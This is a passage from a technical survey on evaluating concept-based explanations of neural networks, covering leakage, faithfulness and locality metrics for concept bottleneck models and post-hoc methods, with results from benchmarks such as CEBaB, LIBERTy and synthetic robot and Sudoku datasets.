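A ranking would also mix models whose scores aren't comparable, such as CBMs and concept embedding models. A ranking suits post-hoc methods even less. TCAV adds no bottleneck to the network it explains, so a high CTL for a CAV's projections would show that the direction correlates with the class, but not that information had bypassed a concept. Post-hoc and label-free CBMs do have a bottleneck, and Parisini and colleagues suggest measuring their leakage on datasets with human concept labels, because the formulas require true concept values to subtract.

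Leakage is more informative when reported with a measure of completeness, which compares the accuracy a flexible classifier reaches from the true concepts alone with that of a black-box baseline. If the concepts are nearly complete, a high CTL is hard to justify, because the model could have used the concepts as labelled. If they are far from complete, we can't expect both low leakage and high accuracy, so readers need to see how each model traded one for the other. The benchmark has to state which concept labels it used, since CUB's concepts are complete only with the voted labels.

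Espinosa Zarlenga recommends testing every new model at several levels of incompleteness, which would turn this single comparison into a curve. Given the results of Verghese and colleagues, intervention tests should also report the loss after each correction, including the worst point, because the first few corrections can do harm even when the model scores well with every concept corrected.

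## Tests of faithfulness: whether a model uses the concepts it reports

A model can get excellent leakage scores without using its concepts, as the energy-based CBM did, so a benchmark also needs tests of faithfulness. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model uses. Researchers apply the word to at least four quantities, and an explanation can score well on one and badly on another.

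### Four meanings of faithfulness

*A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) adds a side branch to an ordinary image classifier. The branch turns the classifier's features into concept values, and a separate small classifier predicts the class from those values alone. The paper defines faithfulness as the small classifier's accuracy on the true labels, which was 62.6% on CUB and 83.3% on AwA2. For a standard CBM, this is the same as task accuracy, which was 64.2% on CUB and 81.6% on AwA2. Random concepts can also predict labels well, so a high score is little evidence of the quality of the concepts.

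The same paper defines "fidelity" as the share of images for which the small classifier and the main network predict the same class. Fidelity was 95.9% on CUB and 97.2% on AwA2, partly because the training loss rewarded agreement. A CBM would get 100% by construction, so Sarkar and colleagues don't apply the measure to it.

The explanation agrees with the main network almost perfectly, but neither score shows that the network uses the concept values that make up the explanation. In this design the network can't use them, because they sit on a side branch. An analyst could overwrite all of them without changing any of the main network's predictions.

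The third meaning of faithfulness is the effect a concept has on the model's output. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) measures this effect inside the network by pushing the activations slightly towards a concept, or erasing the concept from them, and recording how much the output changes. Other studies edit the input instead.

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept projection faithful if it predicts the true concept labels on the task's own images as well as possible. Their definition concerns whether a concept is named correctly and does not involve the label predictor.

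Suppose a network recognises albatrosses by the open sea behind them, but an explanation credits the hooked bill. If nearly all albatross photos show both, the bill predicts both the species and the network's output. An accurate bill detector also meets the criterion used by Schmalwasser and colleagues. The explanation fails only when someone edits the photo, because straightening the bill leaves the prediction unchanged, while replacing the sea with a meadow changes it.

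### The main tests and where they apply

Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score in 2020 for concepts found in a trained network. As Kumar and Ahuja (2025) describe it in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a small neural network learns to turn the concept scores back into activations, and the rest of the original model then makes its predictions from those. The score is

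$$\frac{A_{concepts} - a_r}{A_{model} - a_r}$$

where $A_{concepts}$ is the accuracy after this detour, $A_{model}$ is the original accuracy and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. With 200 species, guessing gives 0.5%. If the model gets 80.5% right and the detour 60.5%, completeness is 0.75. The calculation uses extracted concept scores, not true labels, so leaked information raises it.

TCAV's significance test rules out a direction that is meaningless by chance, but not one that mixes two concepts.

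Concept removal is the most varied test, because researchers can remove a concept from the pixels, the activations, the weights or the bottleneck. Sarkar and colleagues set all concept values above a threshold to zero and predicted the class from what remained. On CUB, this cut the accuracy of their own model's concept branch from 62.6% to 32.6% and the CBM's from 64.2% to 36.1%. They treat a lower final accuracy as a sign of greater faithfulness. But a CBM's prediction depends entirely on its concept values, so its higher accuracy can't mean it uses them less. The values below the threshold probably still helped to identify the species.

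Intervening on a concept value at the bottleneck shows whether the label predictor responds to that value, but not whether the value responds to the attribute in the photo.

| Test | What the researcher does | Post-hoc methods | By-design models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Recovers predictions from concept scores | Yes | Uninformative for a CBM's own predictions; useful for comparing a post-hoc CBM with its original network |
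| TCAV significance | Compares TCAV scores with the value expected by chance | Yes | Only if the researcher fits CAVs inside the model |
| Causal concept effect | Edits the input and measures the change in output | Yes | Yes |
| Concept removal | Erases a concept from the input, network or bottleneck | Yes | Yes |
| Intervention | Overwrites a concept value | Not without extra machinery that makes the network editable | Yes |

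### A sanity check with random explanations

Kumar and Ahuja studied post-hoc methods that discover concepts without labels. They found that each new method came with its own test of faithfulness, and that nobody had compared the tests. They therefore built explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance.

The network was a ResNet-50 that sorts photos into the object classes of Caltech-101. Its last layer is linear, so its weights explain that layer perfectly. Each class's weight vector gives a direction, and the vector's length gives that direction's importance. Kumar and Ahuja then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions as well. A sound test should give a worse score at each step.

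Their own test, SURF, predicts the network's score for class $i$ by adding up the concept scores $p_{ik}$, weighted by the importances $\alpha_{ik}$ that the explanation states:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, p_{ik}$$

It has no parameters to train, because a reader should be able to get from the concepts in an explanation to the prediction without a second neural network. Its two error measures are the average difference between the raw class scores and half the sum of the differences between the class probabilities. The second measure runs from 0 to 1 and appears below.

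| Explanation | Completeness test | ICE's test | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last layer's own weights | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Same directions, random importances | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.862 |
| Random directions and importances | 0.125 | 0.882 | 0.883 |

ICE is a concept discovery method whose test also reconstructs the activations, but without training an extra network. Neither ICE's test nor the completeness test uses the importances, so neither detects random importances. The completeness test gives its best score to the fully random explanation. SURF passes, but it had an advantage because its formula has the same form as the layer it was explaining.

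Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods on this network, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Same top class as the network | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

The random explanation had an error of 0.883, so CRAFT and ConceptSHAP did no better than chance on this measure and CDISCO did worse. Yet CRAFT correctly predicted the network's top class nine times out of ten. Scale could explain some of the error, because multiplying every class score by a constant changes the probabilities without changing their order. But the methods also ranked the classes poorly, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual class scores of 0.37 for the sparse autoencoder and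 at most 0.15 for the others.

One likely cause is that most of these methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class. A direction fitted to photos of chairs can give an arbitrary score to a photo of a crab, and SURF counts errors on every class. MCD and HU-MCD also keep a residual, a leftover part of the activations that improves their scores but can't be shown to users as a concept.

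Kumar and Ahuja recommend SURF as a standard test, reported alongside a separate study of whether people understand the concepts. They reject removal tests because greying out pixels or zeroing a value may not delete the concept cleanly and can produce inputs unlike anything the network has seen. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on earlier work about pixel explanations, and they didn't run their own sanity check on removal tests.

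SURF applies only to a network's final layer. It would be trivial for a CBM with a linear label predictor, but it could measure how closely a post-hoc CBM reproduces the original network.

### Checking explanations against human labels

The metrics in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) compare explanations with annotations instead of with the network. Aysel and colleagues rebuilt the post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues on CUB, using a ResNet-18 trained on the bird species, CAVs for 112 concepts and a single linear layer whose weight $\theta_{jk}$ connects concept $j$ to species $k$.

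Their global importance metric is the cosine similarity between a concept's 200 weights and its labels $V$ across the 200 species:

$$\mathrm{CGIM}_j = \cos\big(\theta_{j\cdot},\, V_{j\cdot}\big)$$

Two variants replace the weights with average concept values, or with the product of the two. The existence metric concerns single photos. It ranks the concepts by their contribution to the predicted species, $\theta_{jk}\hat{u}_{ij}$, where $\hat{u}_{ij}$ is the value of concept $j$ for photo $i$, and computes the share of the top $l$ that the labels mark as present:

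$$\mathrm{CEM}_l = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}\big[q_{ij} \in \Lambda_i\big]$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is the concept ranked $j$-th and $\Lambda_i$ is the set of concepts present. The location metric has the same form, but counts how often the labelled centre of the body part, $p_{ij}$, falls inside the region $\Omega_{ij}$ where the concept's heat map is strongest:

$$\mathrm{CLM}_l = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}\big[p_{ij} \in \Omega_{ij}\big]$$

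CUB gives centres for 12 body parts, to which Aysel and colleagues could match 89 of the 112 concepts.

The post-hoc CBM did badly on all three tests. Many global importance scores were near zero or negative, including -0.63 for "black eye". The most important concept was present in 49.3% of test photos, or 55.4% when the model got the species right. Ranking concepts by their values alone raised the 49.3% to 84.3%, but a concept with a large value and a tiny weight has little influence on the prediction. For location, the region contained the centre of the correct body part 13.3% of the time when it covered a twelfth of the image, and 59.0% when it covered half. A randomly placed region would contain it about 8% and 50% of the time.

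The location result is the most damaging, because the other two metrics can penalise a sensible model. Adding the same number to all 200 of a concept's weights shifts every species' score equally, so no prediction changes, but the global importance score does. A score of -0.63 for an attribute that many species share may therefore mean very little. The existence metric mishandles negative evidence. If a bird has no white throat, and white throats count against its species, a negative concept value times a negative weight gives a positive contribution. "White throat" can then legitimately rank first for a black-throated bird, but the metric counts it as an error.

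All three metrics measure agreement with human labels, but a faithful explanation of a flawed model should sometimes disagree with those labels. If a network infers leg colour from the head, a correct heat map for "grey leg" will highlight the head and fail the location test. Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks, not as measures of how useful an explanation is.

### When post-hoc concepts lose their meaning

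Schmalwasser and colleagues investigated the causes of such failures on Elements, a dataset of generated objects that differ in shape, colour and texture, where every concept label is correct. They trained post-hoc CBMs with different sources of concept examples. To test whether the label predictor masked bad concepts, they replaced it with an oracle classifier, a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

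| Source of concept examples | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained label predictor | Class accuracy, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Images of several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
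| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained label predictor was almost perfect in every row, even where the oracle scored barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. Concept accuracy is also unreliable. Grounding DINO, an object detector, rarely detected the concepts in these simple drawings, but a detector that usually outputs "absent" can still reach 85%. In the second row, concept accuracy was only 70% although the learned directions were nearly identical to the correct ones (cosine 0.97), which suggests that the errors came from the threshold rather than the direction. Cosine similarity can also mislead. It was only 0.02 for the model with random label noise, even though that model's concepts were 98% accurate.

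The first four rows are about a mismatch between the probe images and the task images. A standard result on domain shift limits how much harm this can do:

$$J_{task} \le J_{probe} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d + \text{small terms}$$

$J$ is the expected concept error on each kind of image, and $d$ measures how much the network's representations of the two kinds differ. To estimate $d$, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell probe images from task images and compute $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$ from its error rate $\epsilon$. The estimate is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no errors. It correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy on Elements, and above 0.85 in tests with CUB and Broden. It needs no concept labels for the task, so anyone using a borrowed probe dataset can compute it. The remaining terms are small only if the concept means the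 same thing in both datasets.

For labels generated by another model, the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. Let $\tilde{c}(x)$ be the generated label, $c^*(x)$ the true one and $f(x)$ the activations. Training on the generated labels leads to the best projection for the true ones if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x)) \otimes f(x)\big] = 0$$

that is, if the labelling errors are unrelated to the activations. A model that reports a boat whenever it sees water violates this condition. Strictly speaking, so do random flips, because a flip can only turn a present concept into an absent one or the reverse, so the error depends on the truth. Flips at a rate below one half do less harm because they pull predicted probabilities towards 0.5 without pushing them past it.

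Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring both the size of the errors and their correlation with the activations. Grounding DINO was the best labeller by correlation alone (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), but the oracle results ranked them in the opposite order. The differences in correlation are tiny and Grounding DINO's labels went into a different type of model, but the result still counts against choosing a labeller by correlation. The oracle is the more convincing test, and it works for both families wherever the rule from concepts to classes is known. A leakage score doesn't replace it, since the projection with no concept error still had a label predictor that used leaked information.

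### Changes outside a concept's region

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether a concept's prediction stays the same when only irrelevant parts of the image change. Their most severe metric, locality leakage, has nothing to do with leakage in the usual sense. For each concept $j$, an algorithm keeps the concept's region fixed and searches for the change elsewhere that alters the prediction $g_j$ most:

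$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \max_{x'} \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|$$

On generated images of triangles and squares, CBMs with perfect concept accuracy scored at least 0.4, and those with seven layers scored over 0.9, which means an irrelevant change could almost completely reverse a prediction. Depth seemed to be responsible, because the pattern remained when Raman and colleagues held the number of parameters constant. The positions of the shapes were independent, so the models had no correlation to exploit. However, the search can produce images unlike any real photograph.

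A milder metric compares real images that share a concept's value and takes the largest difference between the model's predictions for that concept. Training on more combinations of concepts reduced this difference. But the metric doesn't use the concept's region in the image, so it measures the consistency of predictions more than their locality.

The third approach covers part of the image with a black patch. The model's prediction for "tail colour" should change when the patch hides the tail but not when it hides the head. The table gives the average change in the concept's predicted probability.

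| Dataset | Model | Relevant part hidden | Irrelevant part hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated shapes | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Generated shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |

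On CUB, hiding the right body part had barely more effect than hiding a wrong one. This fits the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, in which a CBM trained on voted labels predicted body and tail attributes from the head. Raman and colleagues prove that if a concept is closely correlated with enough others, as happens with CUB's voted labels, a model can predict it with low error from those others alone.

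The metrics can rank the models differently. On the generated shapes, the concept embedding model had lower locality leakage than the CBM (0.72 against 1.00), which Raman and colleagues count in its favour, but the CBM distinguished relevant from irrelevant patches far better. Small changes in both columns, as for the concept embedding model on CUB, don't indicate success either, because a concept detector should respond when the evidence for its concept disappears.

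Masking also works for post-hoc methods, but a failure can then mean either that the CAV is bad or that the network really does mix the concepts. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) applies masking to medical images, covering the evidence for a concept and correlating the masking with the change in the concept's response. It compares concepts located by a segmentation model with concepts from a vision-language model. The segmentation model did better for lesions in several datasets, while the vision-language model gave particularly consistent results for blood vessels, a difference that a single average over concepts would have hidden. Using images with a substituted attribute instead avoids the unnatural black patches that masking adds.

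### Edited texts as a reference

Changing one concept is easier in a text than in a photo. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB* by paying crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only one concept changed: food, service, ambiance or noise. A "rude waiter" might become a "friendly waiter" while the praise for the lobster stayed the same. Each text then received five separate judgements, and the majority label matched the intended change in 99% of edits.

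Running a classifier $f$ on both versions gives the individual causal concept effect of changing a concept from $c$ to $c'$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}} = f(x^{c \to c'}) - f(x)$$

An explanation method must predict this difference without seeing the edited text, and its error is the average distance between the predicted and measured differences.

The test compares an explanation with the classifier's behaviour rather than with the truth about restaurants. Changing the service from bad to good raised people's star ratings by 0.98 on average, but raised the predictions of a BERT language model by 1.42. A faithful explanation of that model must therefore give the effect as 1.42. Tests based on human labels miss this difference.

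Abraham and colleagues compared TCAV, ConceptSHAP and several other methods with a simple baseline. The baseline finds another review with the desired combination of predicted concept values, then subtracts the classifier's output for the original review from its output for the match. It beat almost all the other methods, and only two of them matched it on any distance measure. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the baseline received the specific change to predict, whereas TCAV and ConceptSHAP received only the concept and so could not distinguish a change from bad to good service from a change from bad to unmentioned service.

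The 2025 successor *Walk the Talk?* applies the idea to the explanations that language models write about their own answers. It measures each concept's effect by changing its value in the question, then estimates how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is how well the two align. A model that often changes its answer when a candidate's gender is changed, but never mentions gender in its explanations, would score badly.

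*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human editors with a structural causal model, a set of equations that generates each concept from its causes and some random noise. In its CV-screening dataset, gender affects education and work experience, which affect the candidate's rating. GPT-4o writes a personal statement from the concept values, a template and an invented persona. To create the edited version, Toker and colleagues change one concept, recompute everything it affects with the same noise, and have GPT-4o rewrite the statement with its randomness switched off. Two other datasets cover disease detection and workplace violence against nurses. Each has at least eight concepts, compared with CEBaB's four.

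They also introduced order-faithfulness, which checks, for each class, whether an explanation correctly identifies which of two changes to the same text raises the class's probability more. Guessing would be right about half the time. The table averages over up to five classifiers and three datasets, though LEACE, which erases a concept from the activations, was tested only on disease detection with open models.

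| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching texts with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching texts by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching texts by predicted concept values, as in CEBaB's baseline | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Edited texts written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The last two methods ordered the effects no better than chance, although texts edited by a language model had beaten matching in earlier tests on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors, which helps only when human edits are the reference. The two benchmarks also measure different effects. CEBaB's editors held the other concepts fixed, while a change of gender in LIBERTy can also change the candidate's education. A language model editing a LIBERTy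 text has to guess what else would change under an invented causal model.

A CV classifier that ignored gender could still show a gender effect in LIBERTy, because changing the gender in a statement may also change the education it describes. Testing whether a classifier uses gender directly requires edits that hold education and experience fixed, just as CEBaB's edits change one of its four concepts and hold the other three fixed.

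Neither CEBaB's experiments nor LIBERTy's include a CBM, although both datasets have the concept labels to train one. The same pairs of texts could test both post-hoc and explainable-by-design methods. If two reviews differ only in the food they describe, a CBM's food score should change, its service score should stay the same, and its predicted rating should change by the amount that its label predictor assigns to the change in food score.

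## Controlled tests on generated data

LIBERTy generates its data from known equations, so the correct effect of each change is also known. The same approach works for images. A program draws each picture from a list of concept values, and a written rule turns those values into the label. The concept labels are then correct by construction, and the program can redraw a picture with only one concept changed. When a CBM does badly on CUB, the cause could be noisy labels, a missing concept or the model's design. With generated data, researchers can introduce each problem separately.

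### Sprites, shapes and invented birds

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 images, showing a white square, ellipse or heart in every combination of 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 1,024 positions. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) contains 480,000 images of a coloured object in a coloured room, also covering every combination of its factors. Each combination appears exactly once, so the factors are independent, unlike the attributes in CUB after the vote. Researchers first used both datasets to test whether unsupervised models separate the factors. Neither has a classification task, so anyone who trains a CBM on them has to invent one.

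In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) invented 50 bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To find out how much a trained network relies on the beak, they rendered the same bird without one and recorded how far the score for its species dropped. An explanation does well if it ranks the five parts in the same order as the measured drops. The training set also included birds with missing parts, so that such images would not be new to the network.

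All 24 tested combinations of network and explanation method were weak at ranking the five bird parts. One was ProtoPNet, which explains a prediction by matching patches of the image to patches of training images. Of 1,000 patches, only 510 showed a bird part that also appeared in the matching patch. The 24 combinations produce heat maps or example patches, so the results don't apply to TCAV or CBMs. The same measurement would work for any method that can rank the five parts.

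*FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) includes a CBM. Its program draws lung nodules with six attributes, such as roundness and brightness, which determine a grade from 1 to 5. An oval shape raises the grade of a nodule without internal structure but lowers the grade of a nodule with it. The tested models learned this effect of shape only for nodules without internal structure.

With 100 training images, a joint CBM came within one grade of the right answer for 47.8% of nodules, compared with 82.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50 that predicted attributes and grade side by side. The paper's Trust Index helps to locate the problem:

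$$TI = P - \frac{\bar{A}}{P}$$

Here $P$ is accuracy on the grade and $\bar{A}$ is average accuracy on the attributes. Solving for $\bar{A}$ gives about 87% for both models, so the CBM detected the attributes as well as the ResNet did but failed to predict the grade from them. With 1,800 training images, the CBM reached 95.2%. Gallée and colleagues didn't tune the models, so the gap may not reflect what a CBM can do. The index is also a poor summary score, because a model with 80% accuracy on the grade and 64% on the attributes gets the ideal value of 0.

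### A robot benchmark with a known rule

Skirzyński and colleagues ran the most detailed controlled experiments on CBMs. In their decision-support benchmark, a model classifies cartoon robots as Glorps or Drents. The 7,680 robots differ in nine body parts, and the models receive them as 32-by-32-pixel images. At that size, the concept detectors do no better than chance at detecting whether a robot has knees.

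The main rule gives each robot a score:

$$s = 6k + 8\,\text{pointy} - 3\,\text{knees} - 2\,\text{elbows} - 16.5$$

Here $k$ is the number of these five features the robot has: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. The other terms are 1 if the robot has pointy feet, knees or elbows, and 0 if not. The robot is a Glorp with probability $\sigma(4.2\,s)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A robot with a score of 1.5 is almost certainly a Glorp, while one with a score of -0.5 has an 11% probability of being one. Few robots have scores as close to zero as -0.5, so a model given every feature would be right 99% of the time.

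The benchmark's main measure, Gain, compares a CBM after corrections with a black-box baseline $f_0$:

$$\mathrm{Gain}(f, f_0) = \Pr[f_{corr}(x) = y] - \Pr[f_0(x) = y]$$

where $f_{corr}(x)$ is the CBM's prediction once someone has corrected its concepts. A positive Gain means that the CBM and its user together beat the network they would otherwise have used. This is a more demanding test than asking whether corrections help, because a CBM can improve a lot and still end up behind.

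Skirzyński and colleagues trained four by-design architectures with ten random seeds each. They varied the concept list while keeping the rule fixed.

- The true concepts are the seven that the rule uses, apart from elbows, which are never on a list.
- The sampled list imitates annotators who have seen only some of the robots. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, but the training robots have only six of them. The list has one concept for each of those six shapes and none for "pointy".
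- The machine-labelled list has the same concepts as the sampled list, but CLIP supplies the labels.

The table gives accuracy before corrections and after correcting every concept with its true value. The black-box baseline reached 88%.

| Model | True concepts, before | After | Sampled list, before | After | Machine-labelled, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% | 71.9% | 53.6% |
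| Concept embedding model | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% | 82.1% | 73.8% |
| Energy-based CBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% | 83.8% | 72.9% |

The simulated user corrects a robot only if the corrections have more than a 20% chance of changing the prediction, so "every concept" does not cover the robots it leaves alone.

With the true concepts, the CBM has a Gain of about 4 points. One correction per robot achieves nearly all of it, bringing accuracy to 91.8%. The remaining errors come mostly from the missing elbows. Skirzyński and colleagues don't calculate how much the elbows matter, but the published rule lets us do so. If all robots are equally common, elbows determine the type of about 16% of them, and no label predictor that uses only the seven listed concepts can exceed about 93% accuracy.

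### A missing concept that no correction can supply

With the sampled list, the CBM stays about 2 points below the black box even after full correction. In the test set, 40% of robots have a foot shape that never appeared in training. For these robots, the correct value of all six foot concepts is "absent", so they don't indicate whether the foot is pointy. The fully corrected CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

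The same kind of calculation shows that 77% is also the best possible accuracy on the robots with unfamiliar feet for a model given only the true values of the listed concepts. Over the whole test set, the limit is about 87%, just below the black box's accuracy. The CBM therefore used its concepts almost as well as any label predictor could, and a better architecture of the same kind would barely have helped. This calculation is impossible on CUB because the rule is unknown.

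The other three architectures can pass extra information from the image to the label, so in principle they could have recovered the foot shape. None of them beat the black box, and Skirzyński and colleagues traced each failure to a different cause.

In the concept embedding model, the vectors did contain the missing information. A linear classifier trained on the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet identified pointy feet with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on familiar feet instead was 30% to 90% accurate on unfamiliar ones across four seeds. The label predictor had also learned from familiar feet only, so it couldn't use the information reliably.

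The probabilistic CBM replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", and training fits those vectors to the concept detector. If the detector can't recognise knees, the two vectors become nearly identical, so the correction adds almost no information.

Learning an incomplete set of concepts damaged the energy-based CBM's encoding of the image. Retraining the model without the concept terms in the loss raised its accuracy before corrections by 8 points.

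The probabilistic CBM's problem is clearer under a second rule, which makes 87.5% of robots Glorps. The standard CBM's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 97.3% when it received the true values of the true concepts. The probabilistic CBM answered "Glorp" for every robot, and correcting one concept left its accuracy at 87.5%. In medicine, where the rare class is often the one that matters, such a model would look accurate, but an expert would have almost no way to catch the cases it missed.

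### When true labels make predictions worse

The fall from 71.9% to 53.6% on machine-labelled concepts is striking because guessing would give about 50%. Part of the contrast with the other lists comes from a change of model, since the "CBM" for machine-labelled concepts is a label-free CBM, which feeds real-valued scores to its label predictor. But the probabilistic and energy-based CBMs kept the same design throughout and also lost 8 to 11 points.

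The harm might arise because the true values conflict with the meanings that the model learned from CLIP's labels, or because overwriting a concept is harmful whatever the new value. To find out, Skirzyński and colleagues ran a control that "corrected" each model with its own answers. If a detector gives antennae a probability of 0.7, for example, the control enters "present". The table shows the change in accuracy on the robots selected for correction, averaged over limits of one, three and all concepts.

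| Model | True concepts, own answers | True concepts, true values | Machine-labelled, own answers | Machine-labelled, true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0 | +25.4 | -11.3 | -14.7 |
| Concept embedding model | -16.4 | +18.0 | -3.6 | -1.0 |
| Probabilistic CBM | -15.3 | +3.2 | -13.8 | -9.7 |
| Energy-based CBM | -11.2 | -1.6 | -44.5 | -43.2 |

With machine-labelled concepts, overwriting the concept values with the models' own answers did about as much damage as overwriting them with the true values, so most of the harm comes from the overwriting itself. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models depended on leakage and that any correction erases it.

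The control supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. In the label-free CBM, a correction sets the score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values. This erases extra information, but it also gives the label predictor more extreme inputs than it usually receives. Retraining the label predictor on such values would separate the two effects. The energy-based CBM predicts from the image until someone makes a correction and from the concepts afterwards, so its 44-point loss measures the effect of that switch.

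In the columns for true concepts, three of the four architectures lost 11 to 16 points when they received their own answers, even though their training labels were perfect. True values made up for this loss in two models and nearly did in the third. The standard CBM's score changed by 0.0 points, presumably because it already passes rounded values to its label predictor. Intervention tests should include the own-answers control, because the usual curve shows only the net effect of the benefit from correct information and the harm from overwriting.

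The same pattern appeared on real images. On Derm7pt, full correction raised a CBM trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%, while a label-free CBM fell from 69.7% to as low as 60.0% before ending at 68.8%. On 25 CUB species with image-level labels, the CBM trained on human labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6%, and the label-free CBM fell from 84.8% to 44.5%. The CUB result comes from a single seed.

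### Two helpers with the same accuracy

Real users make mistakes, so Skirzyński and colleagues also simulated an expert who gets each concept right 80% of the time. They compared this expert with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was given a larger image of each robot and also answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections gave the CBM 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections, while the language model's gave it 11%.

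The two helpers' results differ because of their answers about knees. The language model was right about knees only half the time, and knees are the concept that most often needs correcting. Swapping only the helpers' answers on knees swapped their results too. With one correction per robot, the CBM's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.0% with the expert and rose from 83.9% to 88.5% with the language model. A helper's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value, because a helper adds little by knowing concepts that the CBM already detects well.

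The knees concept also shows how a sensible-looking constraint can make user corrections less useful. Users sometimes fix the sign of a concept's weight to match their own knowledge. Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight on knees to be zero or higher. Its true value is negative, so training set it to zero. On true concept values, this lowered training accuracy only from 93.0% to 91.5%. Before any corrections, the constrained CBM was more accurate than the unconstrained one because it no longer relied on a detector that performed at chance. But full correction added only 1 to 2 points to its accuracy, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained CBM, so a comparison without user corrections would have favoured the model that was less accurate after them.

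### Sudoku boards and the work a model saves

In the second benchmark, which is about automation, a model classifies an image of a completed Sudoku board, partly typeset and partly handwritten, as valid or invalid. The 27 concepts are the rules that each row, column and block must contain the digits 1 to 9 exactly once, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. Skirzyński and colleagues generated valid boards with an optimisation program and made invalid ones by swapping or duplicating entries. Each of the ten seeds used 1,000 boards, 600 of them for training.

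The model may decline to answer. Its abstention threshold comes from validation boards and aims for 99% accuracy on the boards it does decide. Coverage is the share of boards it decides. For each deferred board, a person checks some of the 27 rules, and the model tries again. WorkSaved subtracts the cost of those checks:

$$\mathrm{WorkSaved} = \mathrm{Coverage} - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|S(x)|}{m}\right]$$

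where $|S(x)|$ is the number of concepts that the person checks on board $x$ and $m$ is 27. For example, the CBM defers about 20% of boards at high resolution. Checking up to three rules on each costs about 2% of the total work and raises coverage from 79.8% to 84.0%, so WorkSaved becomes 81.9%.

| Model | 50 pixels per cell, no checks | Up to 3 | All | 10 pixels per cell, no checks | Up to 3 | All |
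|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 2.6% | | | 4.3% | | |
| CBM | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 58.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 36.4% | 41.6% | 53.4% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 39.6% | 40.5% | 26.5% |
| Energy-based CBM | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 43.4% |

The comparison is uneven, so the black box's tiny score may exaggerate the need for concepts. The CBM's concept detector pools the digits of each row, column and block, so the layout of the rules is built into its design. The black box gets the same digits but has to learn that layout from 600 valid-or-invalid labels. Testing a black box with the same pooling would show how much of the gap comes from training on concepts.

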